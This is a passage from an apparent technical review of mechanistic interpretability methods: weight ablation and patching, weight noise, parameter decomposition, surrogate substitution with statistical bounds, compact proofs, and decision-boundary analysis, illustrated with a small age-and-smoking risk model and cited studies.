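Removing a direction from one component's weights has the same effect as leaving the weights alone and removing that direction from the component's activation on each input. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that every node in the network has the same value under either change. Removing a direction from the weights is therefore a form of zero ablation and shares its drawbacks.

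Patching an activation from another input is a different test. Suppose a component is active at level α, and each unit of activity adds β to the model's score. For a donor input A and a receiving input B, Khemais shows that

- patching changes B's score by β·(α(A) − α(B));
- removing the component changes B's score by −β·α(B).

The effect of patching depends on the difference between the inputs, while the effect of removing the weight depends only on the component's level at B, so you can't predict one result from the other. In the small model, patching the over-50 unit's output from a 70-year-old into a run on a 50-year-old non-smoker adds 2 to the score and raises the flag. Removing the unit's weight doesn't change the 50-year-old's score, because the unit was already at 0.

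The same disagreement appeared in small transformers that Khemais trained to look up a value by its key. A marker in the prompt indicates whether the key appears plainly or in code. In one network, patching the output of the first layer's MLP between the two formats flipped 85% of answers. With the corresponding directions removed from that MLP's weights, the network still got 57% of answers right in the receiving format. The MLP would seem decisive from the patching result alone, but might seem partly dispensable from the weight change alone.

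Removing more can also change the kind of damage. In another of these networks, removing one direction from a single attention head made the network misread 93% of plain keys by decoding them as if they were coded. When Khemais also removed directions from the same layer's MLP, the network read 99.7% of plain keys correctly but misread 97.7% of coded keys by treating them as plain. Either experiment alone would have suggested a different account of what the head does.

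### Noise in modular-addition neurons

Modular addition is a common test case because researchers understand its solutions unusually well. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by n. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that the input to a typical first-layer neuron follows a wave as a or b increases. Neurons whose waves have the same frequency form a cluster. On their account, each cluster favours a set of candidate answers, and the output layer adds up the clusters' contributions so that the correct answer gets the highest score.

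In one network trained with n = 91, they multiplied every weight attached to a cluster's neurons by its own random factor e^s, with s drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The factor is always positive, so no weight changes sign. The network's loss, a measure of its prediction error, stayed stable up to σ = 0.225, where about two thirds of the factors lie between 0.80 and 1.25. The network evidently works without the exact values of these weights. This fits the wave account, since a slightly distorted wave still favours roughly the same answers, but it would fit many other accounts too.

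They also removed neurons from each cluster at random, a few at a time. Deleting an entire four-neuron cluster barely changed accuracy. The cluster may contribute little, or the other clusters may compensate for its loss. McCracken and colleagues prove that, under their model of the neurons, each additional frequency widens the gap between the correct answer's logit and the rest. Losing a small cluster could therefore narrow the gap without changing which answer has the highest logit, which is a reason to record loss as well as accuracy. The noise and removal tests cover a single training run, whereas the evidence for the waves comes from many networks.

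### Are the largest weights the important ones?

Engineers who prune networks to save memory often delete the smallest weights, assuming these matter least. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, using the image classifiers LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 and the image datasets CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet. They studied individual weights, although the title refers to neurons.

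Chen and colleagues first set each weight to zero on its own and ranked the weights by the effect on accuracy. Of the 10% of weights with the largest effects, only about a quarter were also among the 10% with the largest absolute values. If the two rankings were unrelated, the overlap would be about 10%. But deleting one weight from a large network changes accuracy so little that the ranking is mostly noise, and they consider the overlap reliable mainly for LeNet-5, the smallest of the three networks.

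Next they divided the weights into ten equal groups by size and changed one group at a time. As a control, they made the same change to a random 10% of weights and averaged the results of ten draws. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the reported losses in accuracy were:

| Change | Largest 10% of weights | Next 10% | Smallest 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | 45.18 | 14.70 | 1.27 | 6.33 |
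| Subtract a constant | 38.39 | 17.01 | 1.43 | 7.41 |
| Multiply | 74.38 | 5.10 | 1.80 | 5.08 |
| Divide | 79.33 | 3.89 | 1.51 | 3.33 |

Multiplying or dividing weights exaggerates the importance of large weights because it changes them the most. Adding or subtracting a constant changes every weight by the same amount, and changing the largest weights this way still did far more damage than the control. The exception was subtraction in ResNet-18 on Mini-ImageNet, where changing any one of three groups of smaller weights did more damage than changing the group of largest weights.

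The units of these losses are doubtful. The paper labels them as percentage points, but it reports a loss of 72.36 on Mini-ImageNet, where ResNet-18's original accuracy was only about 40%. The losses may be percentages of the original accuracy, in which case comparisons within a row still hold. The paper gives no estimates of variance, so small differences from the control could be due to chance.

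In a third experiment, they set a group of weights to zero, held them there and retrained the rest of the network. The two ResNets recovered on CIFAR-10 after losing any group except the largest 10% of weights. Without those, they did no better than guessing, even after retraining. Dividing that group further showed that the lasting damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing the other bands. The experiment identifies weights that a network can learn to do without, which may include weights it was using before they were removed.

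A weight's size is therefore a poor predictor of whether it matters, although the largest weights as a group are unusually sensitive. This is a strong reason to test a subgraph against control weights of similar size.

### Naming errors in a damaged model and in patients

In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) used weight noise to compare a model with people who have aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. Many theories of speech hold that people name a picture in two stages, first choosing a word by its meaning and then assembling its sounds. The model, LLaVA 1.6, takes images as input and answers in text by choosing among pieces of written words. It has no stage for assembling sounds. Yang and colleagues predicted that noise would make it produce meaning-related errors on the same pictures as patients, but not sound-related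 ones.

The patients were 88 people with long-term aphasia, who named the 175 pictures of a standard clinical test over 1,007 sessions. The experimenters picked one of the model's 40 layers, randomly chose between 10% and 100% of that layer's units, and multiplied each of those units' weights by 1 + ε. They used ten noise levels, with standard deviations from 1.1 to 2.0, and repeated every combination with 50 seeds, for a total of about 37 million picture-naming attempts. They trained a classifier on expert-labelled answers and used it to sort the responses into eight categories.

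For each category, they calculated the rank correlation across the 175 pictures between how often patients gave that kind of response and how often the model did:

| Response | Predicted to match? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | 0.498 |
| Unrelated word | yes | 0.435 |
| No response | no clear prediction | 0.420 |
| Mixed: related in both meaning and sound | yes | 0.405 |
| Nonword that sounds like the target | no clear prediction | 0.345 |
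| Semantic: "dog" for "cat" | yes | 0.320 |
| Formal: "mat" for "cat" | no | 0.112 |
| Neologism: invented word unlike the target | no | 0.084 |

The first six correlations are statistically significant and the last two are not. For correct responses, the correlation rose from 0.134 with no noise to between 0.50 and 0.55 under moderate to strong noise, with a peak of 0.570. Across seeds, which vary only the noise, the correlation ranged only from 0.488 to 0.508. Resampling the pictures gives a much wider 95% interval, from 0.374 to 0.605.

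Yang and colleagues preferred noise because it weakens the signal that the weights carry while preserving their general statistical structure. Similarly, an influential theory of aphasia supposes that damage weakens connections in the brain. Noise allows many degrees of damage, and they could apply it to one layer at a time. They objected that pruning also changes the architecture, because it removes connections, and that setting activations to zero tends to cause sudden collapse. They considered activation patching a test of whether a component is sufficient to produce an effect, which is a different question. They did not run any of these alternatives for comparison.

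This noise changes individual weights substantially. With a standard deviation of 1.1, it flips the sign of about 18% of the affected weights, and with 2.0, about 31%. The mildest condition lowered the rate of correct answers by only 5 to 10 percentage points because it affected a tenth of the units in one layer.

Several of their other results weaken the contrast between the categories. In one layer, formal errors reached a correlation of 0.27, as high as the best result for correct answers in any of the four smaller models they also tested. More seriously, they ran those smaller models with different software and found a match in only one or two categories. When they ran the original model with that software, it matched in just as few. The six-category pattern therefore depends on something in how they ran the model, and they leave the cause to a separate study.

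The experiment does show that the location of the damage affects which pictures become hard. For correct answers, the correlation was about 0.10 when the noise was in layers 5 and 6 (counting from 0), 0.53 in layer 22 and 0.42 in the last layer. Noise in any layer also disturbs every layer after it, so these results don't establish that the model chooses words in layer 22.

The result also doesn't identify a subgraph, because the experimenters chose units at random within a layer and so didn't test any particular set. To test a proposed naming circuit this way, someone would have to add noise to its weights, add the same noise to equally many weights of similar size elsewhere in the same layers, and show that only the noise in the circuit produced the predicted errors.

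### Adversarial parameter decomposition

All these experiments start with parts chosen in advance, such as a unit, a layer or a group of large weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use weight perturbation to find the parts. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, looks for a way to split a model's weights into simple pieces so that the model needs only a few of them for each input.

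It begins by writing each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts plus a remainder:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ.

Each part reads one direction of the incoming activation, v_c, and writes to one direction, u_c. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.

A second neural network then estimates the causal importance g of every part at every position in the text, from 0 to 1. An importance of 0 means the network predicts that removing the part, wholly or partly, won't affect the output, and 1 means that the part has to stay.

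To test these predictions, the method multiplies each part by a number m between its predicted importance g and 1. A part with importance 1 therefore stays unchanged, while a part with importance 0 can be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1. The method always treats the remainder as having importance 0. It then measures the KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's. It chooses some sets of multipliers at random and finds others, called adversarial ablations, by using gradient ascent to make the divergence as large as possible.

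Training adjusts the parts and the importance estimates together. It penalises damage from both kinds of ablation, high importance estimates, and parts that many inputs need. The last two penalties push the method towards explanations with few, specialised parts.

Requiring that unimportant parts be removable in any combination is stricter than requiring only that they be removable all at once. The method then has to count both members of a cancelling pair as important, even though removing them together changes nothing. The stricter requirement also rules out lookup tables unrelated to how the model works. Someone could build one by inventing, for each training input, a separate part that reproduces the model's output on that input alone, and adding one more part to make the sum come out right. This would pass a test that removes every other part, but it fails when some of them stay in,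 because they interfere.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 were still in use at the end of training. On average, the model needed 205 parts at each position, or 2.1% of those in use. Keeping only the parts with an importance above zero raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after 11.8% of its training compute, so keeping only those parts loses a substantial amount of what it learned.

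The adversarial results depend heavily on how long the search runs:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 320 steps, the search had found combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose partial removal wrecks the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because an adversary can combine tiny interferences that never matter in practice. They say they don't know how much robustness is enough, and that this decomposition has less than they would like. For now, an importance of 0 is good evidence that a part can be removed under ordinary ablations, but not that it can be removed under every ablation.

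The type of ablation also affects how large a circuit looks. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a closing ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of parts that could make this prediction with the others switched off, and found one with 14 parts. This set failed completely under adversarial ablation, and the set that could withstand such ablations was much larger. The prediction clearly depended in part on two of the 14. Removing them from the full model one at a time lowered the probability to 0.158 and 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046.

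Removing the part u_c v_cᵀ has the same effect as setting the activation it reads, v_c·a, to zero. Zero is therefore a built-in replacement value, although Bushnaq and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method needs none. This probably caused trouble in the bracket study, where removing one part in the last attention layer essentially destroyed the prediction. They suspect that the part mostly sets the usual size of later activations and does nothing specific to brackets.

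They also tested their interpretation of one part by editing it. The part responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)", and they changed its output direction so that the model would complete them as surprised faces, ":o". The edit worked, with some side effects elsewhere. A conventional fine-tuning method given 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, and they describe the emoticon case as cherry-picked. Still, a successful edit of this kind supports a claim about when the part is active, whereas removing the part and measuring the total damage would not support such a claim.

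### When the explanation changes but the behaviour doesn't

Small weight changes can also test explanations of a network. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, searched for slight changes to image classifiers that would alter the circuits researchers find in them. Researchers often identify these circuits with attribution scores, which estimate how much each connection contributes to a chosen unit. The changes cut the correlation between the original and new scores from nearly 1 to about 0.6, while the chosen unit kept its function.

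Nanfack and colleagues designed these changes to mislead, so random noise of the same size might have much less effect. But a model's behaviour can still stay the same while the explanation of it changes. Someone who perturbs a model's weights and finds its outputs unchanged should repeat the circuit analysis on the perturbed model before calling the circuit robust.

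## Input-output sampling: finding the function a subgraph computes

Input-output sampling leaves the model unchanged. The experimenter records what enters a subgraph and what comes out, then looks for a simple function that gives the same outputs. In the small model, samples at three ages settle the question that ablation left open:

| Age | Subgraph's output | Rival's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 0 |
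| 50 | 0 | 1 |
| 70 | 2 | 2 |

The rival hypothesis, that risk rises steadily with age, is wrong at ages 30 and 50 but right at 70. Sampling only 70-year-olds would therefore not have shown which of the two hypotheses describes the function the model computes.

### Fitting a surrogate and substituting it

Ruling out one wrong function can still leave others that fit the three outputs. The parabola 0.005·(a − 50)², a natural first guess for a U-shaped risk, passes through all three exactly, but at age 40 it gives 0.5 while the subgraph outputs 1. A flexible enough function can pass through every point used to fit it, so the experimenter has to hold back some inputs and test the surrogate on those.

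With samples from every age between 30 and 70, the best-fitting parabola is about 0.0047·(a − 50)² + 0.375. It accounts for 94% of the variance in the subgraph's output and does about as well on held-out ages from the same range. But it is still the wrong function, because it rounds off the point of the V, giving 0.375 at age 50 instead of 0.

The next step is to replace the subgraph with the surrogate and run the whole model. With the parabola installed, 98.4% of people get the same answer as before, and the rest are all within half a year of an age where the answer switches. With the rival installed, only 62.5% get the same answer, even though the model still flags half the population. Substitution therefore rules out the rival, but the parabola nearly passes because the final comparison uses only the sign of the score. Since substitution tests only whether a surrogate is good enough for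 the rest of the model, checking that it is the right function requires comparing its outputs directly with the subgraph's.

Surrogates are also common in explanations of single predictions. LIME, a widely used tool, fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one prediction. Merry and colleagues point out that sampling a subgraph applies much the same technique to a broader claim about what the subgraph does across all inputs.

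### Natural inputs and values set by hand

An experimenter can feed any age into the small model, but a subgraph deep inside a network takes activations as its input. The experimenter can run the model on ordinary inputs and record the activations that reach the subgraph, or set them by hand.

The two methods can support different conclusions. In the small model, the adding node receives r₁ and r₂ from the two ReLU units and multiplies each by 0.1. At least one of them is 0 at every age, so no recorded input can distinguish 0.1·(r₁ + r₂) from 0.1·max(r₁, r₂). If we set both to 10 by hand, the node contributes 2, whereas the maximum would give 1, but no person's age produces that input. Both formulas therefore correctly describe how the model treats people, but only the sum correctly describes what the node computes.

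Setting values by hand also lets researchers test rare inputs and independently vary inputs that usually rise and fall together, such as age and blood pressure. As with ablation, however, the chosen activations may never occur when the model runs normally. Recorded activations avoid that problem but consist mostly of common cases.

### How much agreement on a sample establishes

Suppose the surrogate and the subgraph disagree on a share *p* of all inputs. The probability that n independent random inputs show no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

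p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

An experimenter who finds no disagreement in n samples can therefore be 95% confident that the true disagreement rate is below about 3/n, or 1% for 300 samples. The fitted parabola changes 1.6% of answers when substituted, so it would pass a test on 50 random people 44% of the time, but would pass a test on 300 less than 1% of the time.

Rare deviations are much harder to catch. If the surrogate fails on one input in 10,000, a set of 300 samples will include no failures about 97% of the time, and it takes about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. When sampling finds a few disagreements, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the upper limit on the disagreement rate. For example, one disagreement in 300 samples raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

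The 3/n limit assumes that the experimenter fixed the surrogate before drawing the test inputs, so it doesn't apply if they repair the surrogate after a failure and reuse the same inputs. When the outputs are continuous, the experimenter also has to decide in advance how large a difference counts as a disagreement.

More importantly, the limit applies only to the distribution the samples came from. If everyone in the sample were 50 or older, the straight line 0.1·(a − 50) would match the subgraph on any number of samples, but at age 30 the line would give −2 and the subgraph 2.

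### Four axioms and a satisfiability checker

An explanation of a whole network usually has several steps, and sampling can test each of them. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, write the explanation as a program with one step for each stage of the network. One set of functions translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. Four axioms then state what has to match, on all but a share ε of inputs:

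| Axiom | What the experimenter runs | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | the network and the program, each from the start up to a given step | the state after that step |
| Component equivalence | one step of the program, starting from the network's own translated state | the state after that step |
| Prefix replaceability | the network, with everything up to a given step replaced by the program | the final answer |
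| Component replaceability | the network, with only that step replaced | the final answer |

The equivalence axioms compare internal states, and the replaceability axioms are substitution tests. Prefixes need their own tests because errors can accumulate across steps. If each step is wrong on a share ε of inputs, we can conclude only that i steps together are wrong on at most a share i·ε, which guarantees nothing once i reaches 1/ε.

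Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer they had trained on the logic problem 2-SAT. Each input is a formula with ten clauses and up to five true-or-false variables. Each clause requires at least one of two conditions to hold, as in "x₁ or not x₂". The model has to decide whether at least one of the possible assignments of true and false, of which there are at most 32, satisfies every clause. It answered correctly on 99.76% of its test formulas.

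In their account, the first layer reads the clauses, and the second layer's MLP checks the formula against particular assignments. Only 34 of the MLP's 512 neurons have an appreciable effect on the answer, and the model outputs "satisfiable" if any of them is active enough. To describe each neuron, they fitted a decision tree with at most four leaves. The tree's input is which of the 32 assignments satisfy the formula, and it predicts whether the neuron's activation exceeds 0.5. They also tried simpler rules, which predict that a neuron is active if any assignment on a short list satisfies the formula. For one neuron, the tree requires that a certain assignment satisfy the formula and that two others don't, while the simpler rule ignores those two.

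The results below are upper 95% confidence limits on the rate of disagreement:

| Part of the explanation | Internal state differs | Final answer changes after substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Checking assignments, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Checking assignments, simpler rules | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The 0.004% is 3/n, where n is the 80,000 test formulas, all of which were handled correctly. More surprisingly, the next two rows show that the trees predict which neurons are active better than the simpler rules do, but the simpler rules work better as a substitute.

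Between them, the simpler published rules cover all 32 assignments, so a program that uses them always answers correctly and can disagree with the model only where the model is wrong. The trees' exceptions switch neurons off for some satisfiable formulas, occasionally leaving none active. The simpler program therefore scores well by solving the problem, but it reproduces none of the model's mistakes. This is similar to the indirect-object circuits that match GPT-2's correct answers but few of its errors.

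Substitution also depended on how the symbols were translated back into activations. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* sets each neuron that the program marks as active to 2, well above the real network's threshold of 0.5. Without this boost, up to 24.9% of answers changed with the trees and up to 13.5% with the simpler rules. In the real model, the activations of several moderately active neurons may have to add up before the answer becomes "satisfiable", so the rule that any one active neuron is enough is a simplification.

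Experimenters must also choose which differences count. The clause-reading step matched perfectly when "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" counted as the same clause, but the disagreement limit rose to 84.9% when their order had to match too. Ignoring the order is reasonable here because it makes no logical difference. The choice is harder to justify in the study's second case, an existing explanation of a modular-addition network. One intermediate step in that explanation matched perfectly when two states counted as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream. When the experimenters instead compared the values rounded to one decimal place, the step failed on essentially every input.

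To show what the prefix tests add, Palumbo and colleagues replaced 1% of the clauses the program read with random ones. The results of the component tests of later steps did not change, because each of those tests starts from the network's own state. But in the prefix tests, disagreement over the final answer rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

An explanation can pass all four tests and still be wrong. Redundancy can hide an error in the description of one part, just as it can hide the damage from ablating one. Replacing several parts at once would reveal the error, but Palumbo and colleagues have no efficient way to test every combination. A flexible translation function can also do part of the computation and hide an error in the program. Allowing only linear translation functions reduces that risk.

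### Surrogates outside the data they were fitted to

At age 90, the fitted parabola gives 7.9, but the subgraph gives 4. The experimenter could not have detected this difference from the samples at ages 30 to 70.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) documented the same problem in transformers. Researchers often study a simplified version of a network, such as one that keeps only the few directions in which its activations vary most. These versions closely matched the originals on data like the training data, but less closely on unfamiliar structures, deeper nesting and other programming languages. Sometimes the simplified version generalised better than the original, which is also a failure if the aim is to explain the original.

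One likely reason is that how much variation a feature causes is a poor guide to whether the model uses it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. Keeping only the two directions with the most variation preserved perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard feature was at chance unless at least four were kept. If the hard feature rarely affected the answer in the test data, a surrogate without it could pass.

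Surrogates have since become a standard tool for studying language models. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations from a small number of active features, and a transcoder imitates an MLP's output in the same way. Researchers label the features and treat the active ones as a description of what the model is doing. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether these descriptions stay the same when the input is paraphrased. For nine surrogates in five model families, they used the Jaccard index to compare the 20 most active features before and after paraphrasing. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, the average index across layers was between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the surrogate. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, it was between 0.13 and 0.54. An index of 0.13 means only about 5 of the 20 features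 were in both lists.

This instability may come partly from the models themselves. GPT-2, for instance, predicted a different next token after 21% of the one-word changes, so a faithful surrogate's features should sometimes change too. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bounded the largest gap between any number in the surrogate's output and the corresponding number in the output it is meant to reproduce. A search for inputs that produce large gaps gives a lower limit, and a formal verifier, which computes what can happen anywhere in a region of activations, gives an upper limit. In GPT-2, both limits grew so large in later layers that Ladner and Althoff doubt the surrogates allow meaningful interpretation.

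Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier's bounds in mind cut the upper limit by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could guarantee that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive. These guarantees cover one layer at a time, over a region built around the activations that the altered sentences produced, because the verifiers can't yet handle a complete language model. (*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* certifies circuits, rather than surrogates, over continuous regions of inputs.)

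### Compact proofs

Running every input leaves no gaps between samples, but the resulting list of outputs explains little. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes this objection to an earlier study that described an MLP by listing its output for every input. The description was as large as the function it described, and the method would be infeasible for larger sets of inputs.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation of a model to prove a lower limit on its accuracy over all inputs without running them all. They write a program that computes this limit from the model's weights. The limit must be valid even if the explanation is false, so a false explanation usually produces a weak guarantee but never a false one. They judge the explanation by how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the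 true accuracy and by how much computation the proof takes. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which sets out criteria for judging explanations of networks, treats the first as a measure of the explanation's accuracy and the second as a measure of its simplicity.

Their test case was a one-layer transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The model works by attending far more to larger numbers, with each step up multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and then copying whatever it attends to. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such models and tried 102 proof strategies on them. Four of the strategies show the trade-off:

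| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating out averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input. It relies on a theorem that a model with this architecture must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other distinct number. The third proof also uses the attention pattern. Numbers well below the maximum receive little attention, so the proof uses a worst-case bound on their contribution instead of checking each one.

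Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation in which the replacement is the most damaging value possible. Assuming the worst value can weaken the guarantee more than necessary. A proof that takes little compute may use different worst-case values for the same number in two parts of the calculation, although the number has only one value for any real input. Separating each part's average effect from its variation avoids much of this unnecessary weakening, which is why the third proof guarantees twice as much as the fourth for about the same compute.

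Small errors are a more serious obstacle. The matrix that controls attention is a product of several others, and replacing it with a much simpler matrix introduces little error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each factor separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee useless. In practice the errors mostly don't combine that way, but there may be no short explanation of why.

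*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses compact proofs to compare competing explanations of how a network works. The networks it studies receive two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. Earlier researchers had published two accounts of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues proposed a third and built an idealised network that follows it exactly. The real network must give the right answer whenever the idealised network scores that answer above every other by more than the two networks' scores can ever differ.

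Across 100 trained networks, the proof took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 of the 100 departed from their account in identifiable ways. The average guaranteed accuracy for the other 55 was 91.7%. A proof based on one of the earlier accounts guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network.

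The earlier account had passed causal tests, but these were weak evidence for it. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the account could not be true, the results pointed in the same direction. The failed proof doesn't conclusively refute the account, though, because the account does describe real patterns in the weights, and a better translation of it into a proof might have guaranteed something.

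Nobody needs such a proof to learn that these small networks are accurate, because running them is cheap. Its value is as a test of the explanation, and until recently every new kind of model needed its own proof, written by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a surrogate that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. The error limit grows from layer to layer:

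εₗ ≤ Kₗ·εₗ₋₁ + tₗ.

Here εₗ is the error limit at layer l, Kₗ is the most the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and tₗ is the new error at that layer. Much of the new error arises because the proof treats features separately, although they interact inside the MLPs. Training the crosscoder to reduce these interactions helped. In one layer of a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance recovered by the full reconstruction with this crosscoder, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. The resulting limits are informative within a single MLP layer but still guarantee nothing about the whole model.

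## Decision boundary analysis: where the answer changes

With the best-fitting parabola installed, the small model flags non-smokers under 34.5 or over 65.5, instead of under 35 or over 65. Few people are between 65 and 65.5, so a random sample can easily miss the difference.

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a model's answer switches, and testing a claim about where it lies requires inputs close to it. Suppose someone claims that the model starts flagging non-smokers at 65. The model would give the expected answers at ages 50 and 70 if the boundary were anywhere between them, so ages 64 and 66 are a much stricter test.

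### Finding a boundary

Bisection starts with two inputs that get different answers, such as non-smokers aged 50 and 70. The experimenter tests the midpoint and keeps the half whose ends get different answers. The model doesn't flag a 60-year-old non-smoker, so a boundary must lie between 60 and 70. Each further run halves the gap, and ten runs shrink the original 20 years to about a week. Testing 100 non-smokers of random ages from 30 to 70 would leave an average gap of about 0.8 years around the boundary.

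Bisection can't start from two inputs that give the same answer. The model flags non-smokers at both 30 and 70, so an experimenter who tried only those ages might conclude that age makes no difference. Even when the two answers differ, bisection finds only one boundary, and there may be others.

When there are few input dimensions, it helps to test a regular grid first. For the small model, the grid can be the 82 combinations of whole-number age and smoking status. Bisection can then refine each boundary that the grid reveals:

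| | Non-smokers flagged | Smokers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real model | below 35 and above 65 | below 45 and above 55 |
| Rival | above 60 | above 40 |

The two models flag equal shares of people but have no boundary in common.

A grid can still miss two boundaries that lie between the same two neighbouring points. It also becomes impractical as inputs are added, since testing ten values for each of twelve inputs would take a trillion runs. Researchers can instead vary one or two inputs and hold the others fixed, but the boundary they find may apply only to those fixed values.

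Boundaries in large models can also be irregular. *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) mapped how language models classify new points after seeing labelled examples in the prompt. The boundaries were jagged even when a straight line could have separated the two classes. Bisection along one line would find a real switching point on such a boundary, but bisection along a nearby line might find a quite different one.

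A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one respect and get different answers. The model flags a 58-year-old smoker but not a 58-year-old non-smoker, so smoking decides the answer at that age. The rival gives the same two answers, so this pair can't distinguish them. Running the real model on non-smokers aged 34 and 36 is enough to refute the rival, because it flags only the younger one, which would be impossible if risk rose steadily with age.

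### Moving a boundary

A boundary depends on the whole model, so finding it doesn't show which part is responsible. To find out, the experimenter alters a part and searches for the boundary again. Setting the output of the small model's under-50 unit to 0 removes the boundaries at 35 and 45 but leaves those at 55 and 65. Fixing the whole age part at its mean removes all four.

Small changes give more detail. If the experimenter lowers every score by δ, each boundary moves by about

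δ / |slope|,

where the slope is how fast the score changes with the input at the boundary. In the small model the slope is 0.1 per year, so changing the constant from −1.5 to −1.7 moves the upper boundaries from 65 to 67 and from 55 to 57. In the rival the slope is 0.05, and the same change moves the non-smokers' boundary from 60 to 64.

Changing the constant and searching for the boundaries again can distinguish functions that originally have the same boundaries. The parabola 0.005·(a − 50)² + 0.375 gives boundaries at 35, 45, 55 and 65, the same as the real model's, so substituting it changes no answers. But at age 50 it outputs 0.375, while the real subgraph outputs 0. With the constant at −1.7, the parabola's upper boundaries are at 66.3 and 58.1, instead of the real model's 67 and 57. Repeating the search with many different constants would trace out the subgraph's curve.

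A part can also have a large effect on the score but change few answers, if most inputs are far from the boundary. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that ablating five attention heads in OLMo 1B, a small open language model, lowered the logit difference on the Greater-Than task by 1.98 but accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. In a related model, OLMoE, the two measures ranked two groups of heads differently. Ablating one group lowered the logit difference by 2.33 and accuracy by 4.6 points, while ablating the other lowered the logit difference by 2.21 and accuracy by 6.0 points.

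### Putting an interval on the location

The small model always gives the same answer to the same input, so a boundary must lie between the two ends of the last bisection step. A language model's answer may also depend on wording and other details that the experimenter doesn't care about. The boundary is then the point where its answer is yes half the time.

A standard way to estimate this point is to fit a logistic curve to the share of yes answers at each input value x:

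F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − α)/β)).

Here α is the boundary, and β determines how gradually the answer changes. *Effect factors of motion aftereffect in depth* (2025), a study of human vision, used this method to find when people judge that moving dots are coming towards them. It estimated confidence intervals with 2,000 bootstrap repetitions, and measured the effect of an earlier stimulus as the shift in α from a baseline. An experimenter could estimate the shift in α between an intact and an ablated model in the same way. Each bootstrap repetition should resample whole wordings, because answers to the same wording are related, and should use the same sample for both models.

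The logistic curve can represent only one boundary, so each boundary needs its own fit. A single curve fitted to all non-smokers in the small model would be flat at 25%, because the model flags as many people at the young end as at the old end.

Sometimes there is no boundary to estimate because the model gives nearly every input the same answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested language models on judging whether texts were written by AI, after a prompt that stated what share of them were. It measured the models' criterion (how much evidence they need before answering "AI") separately from their sensitivity (how well they tell the two kinds of text apart). Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share, so the criterion couldn't move.

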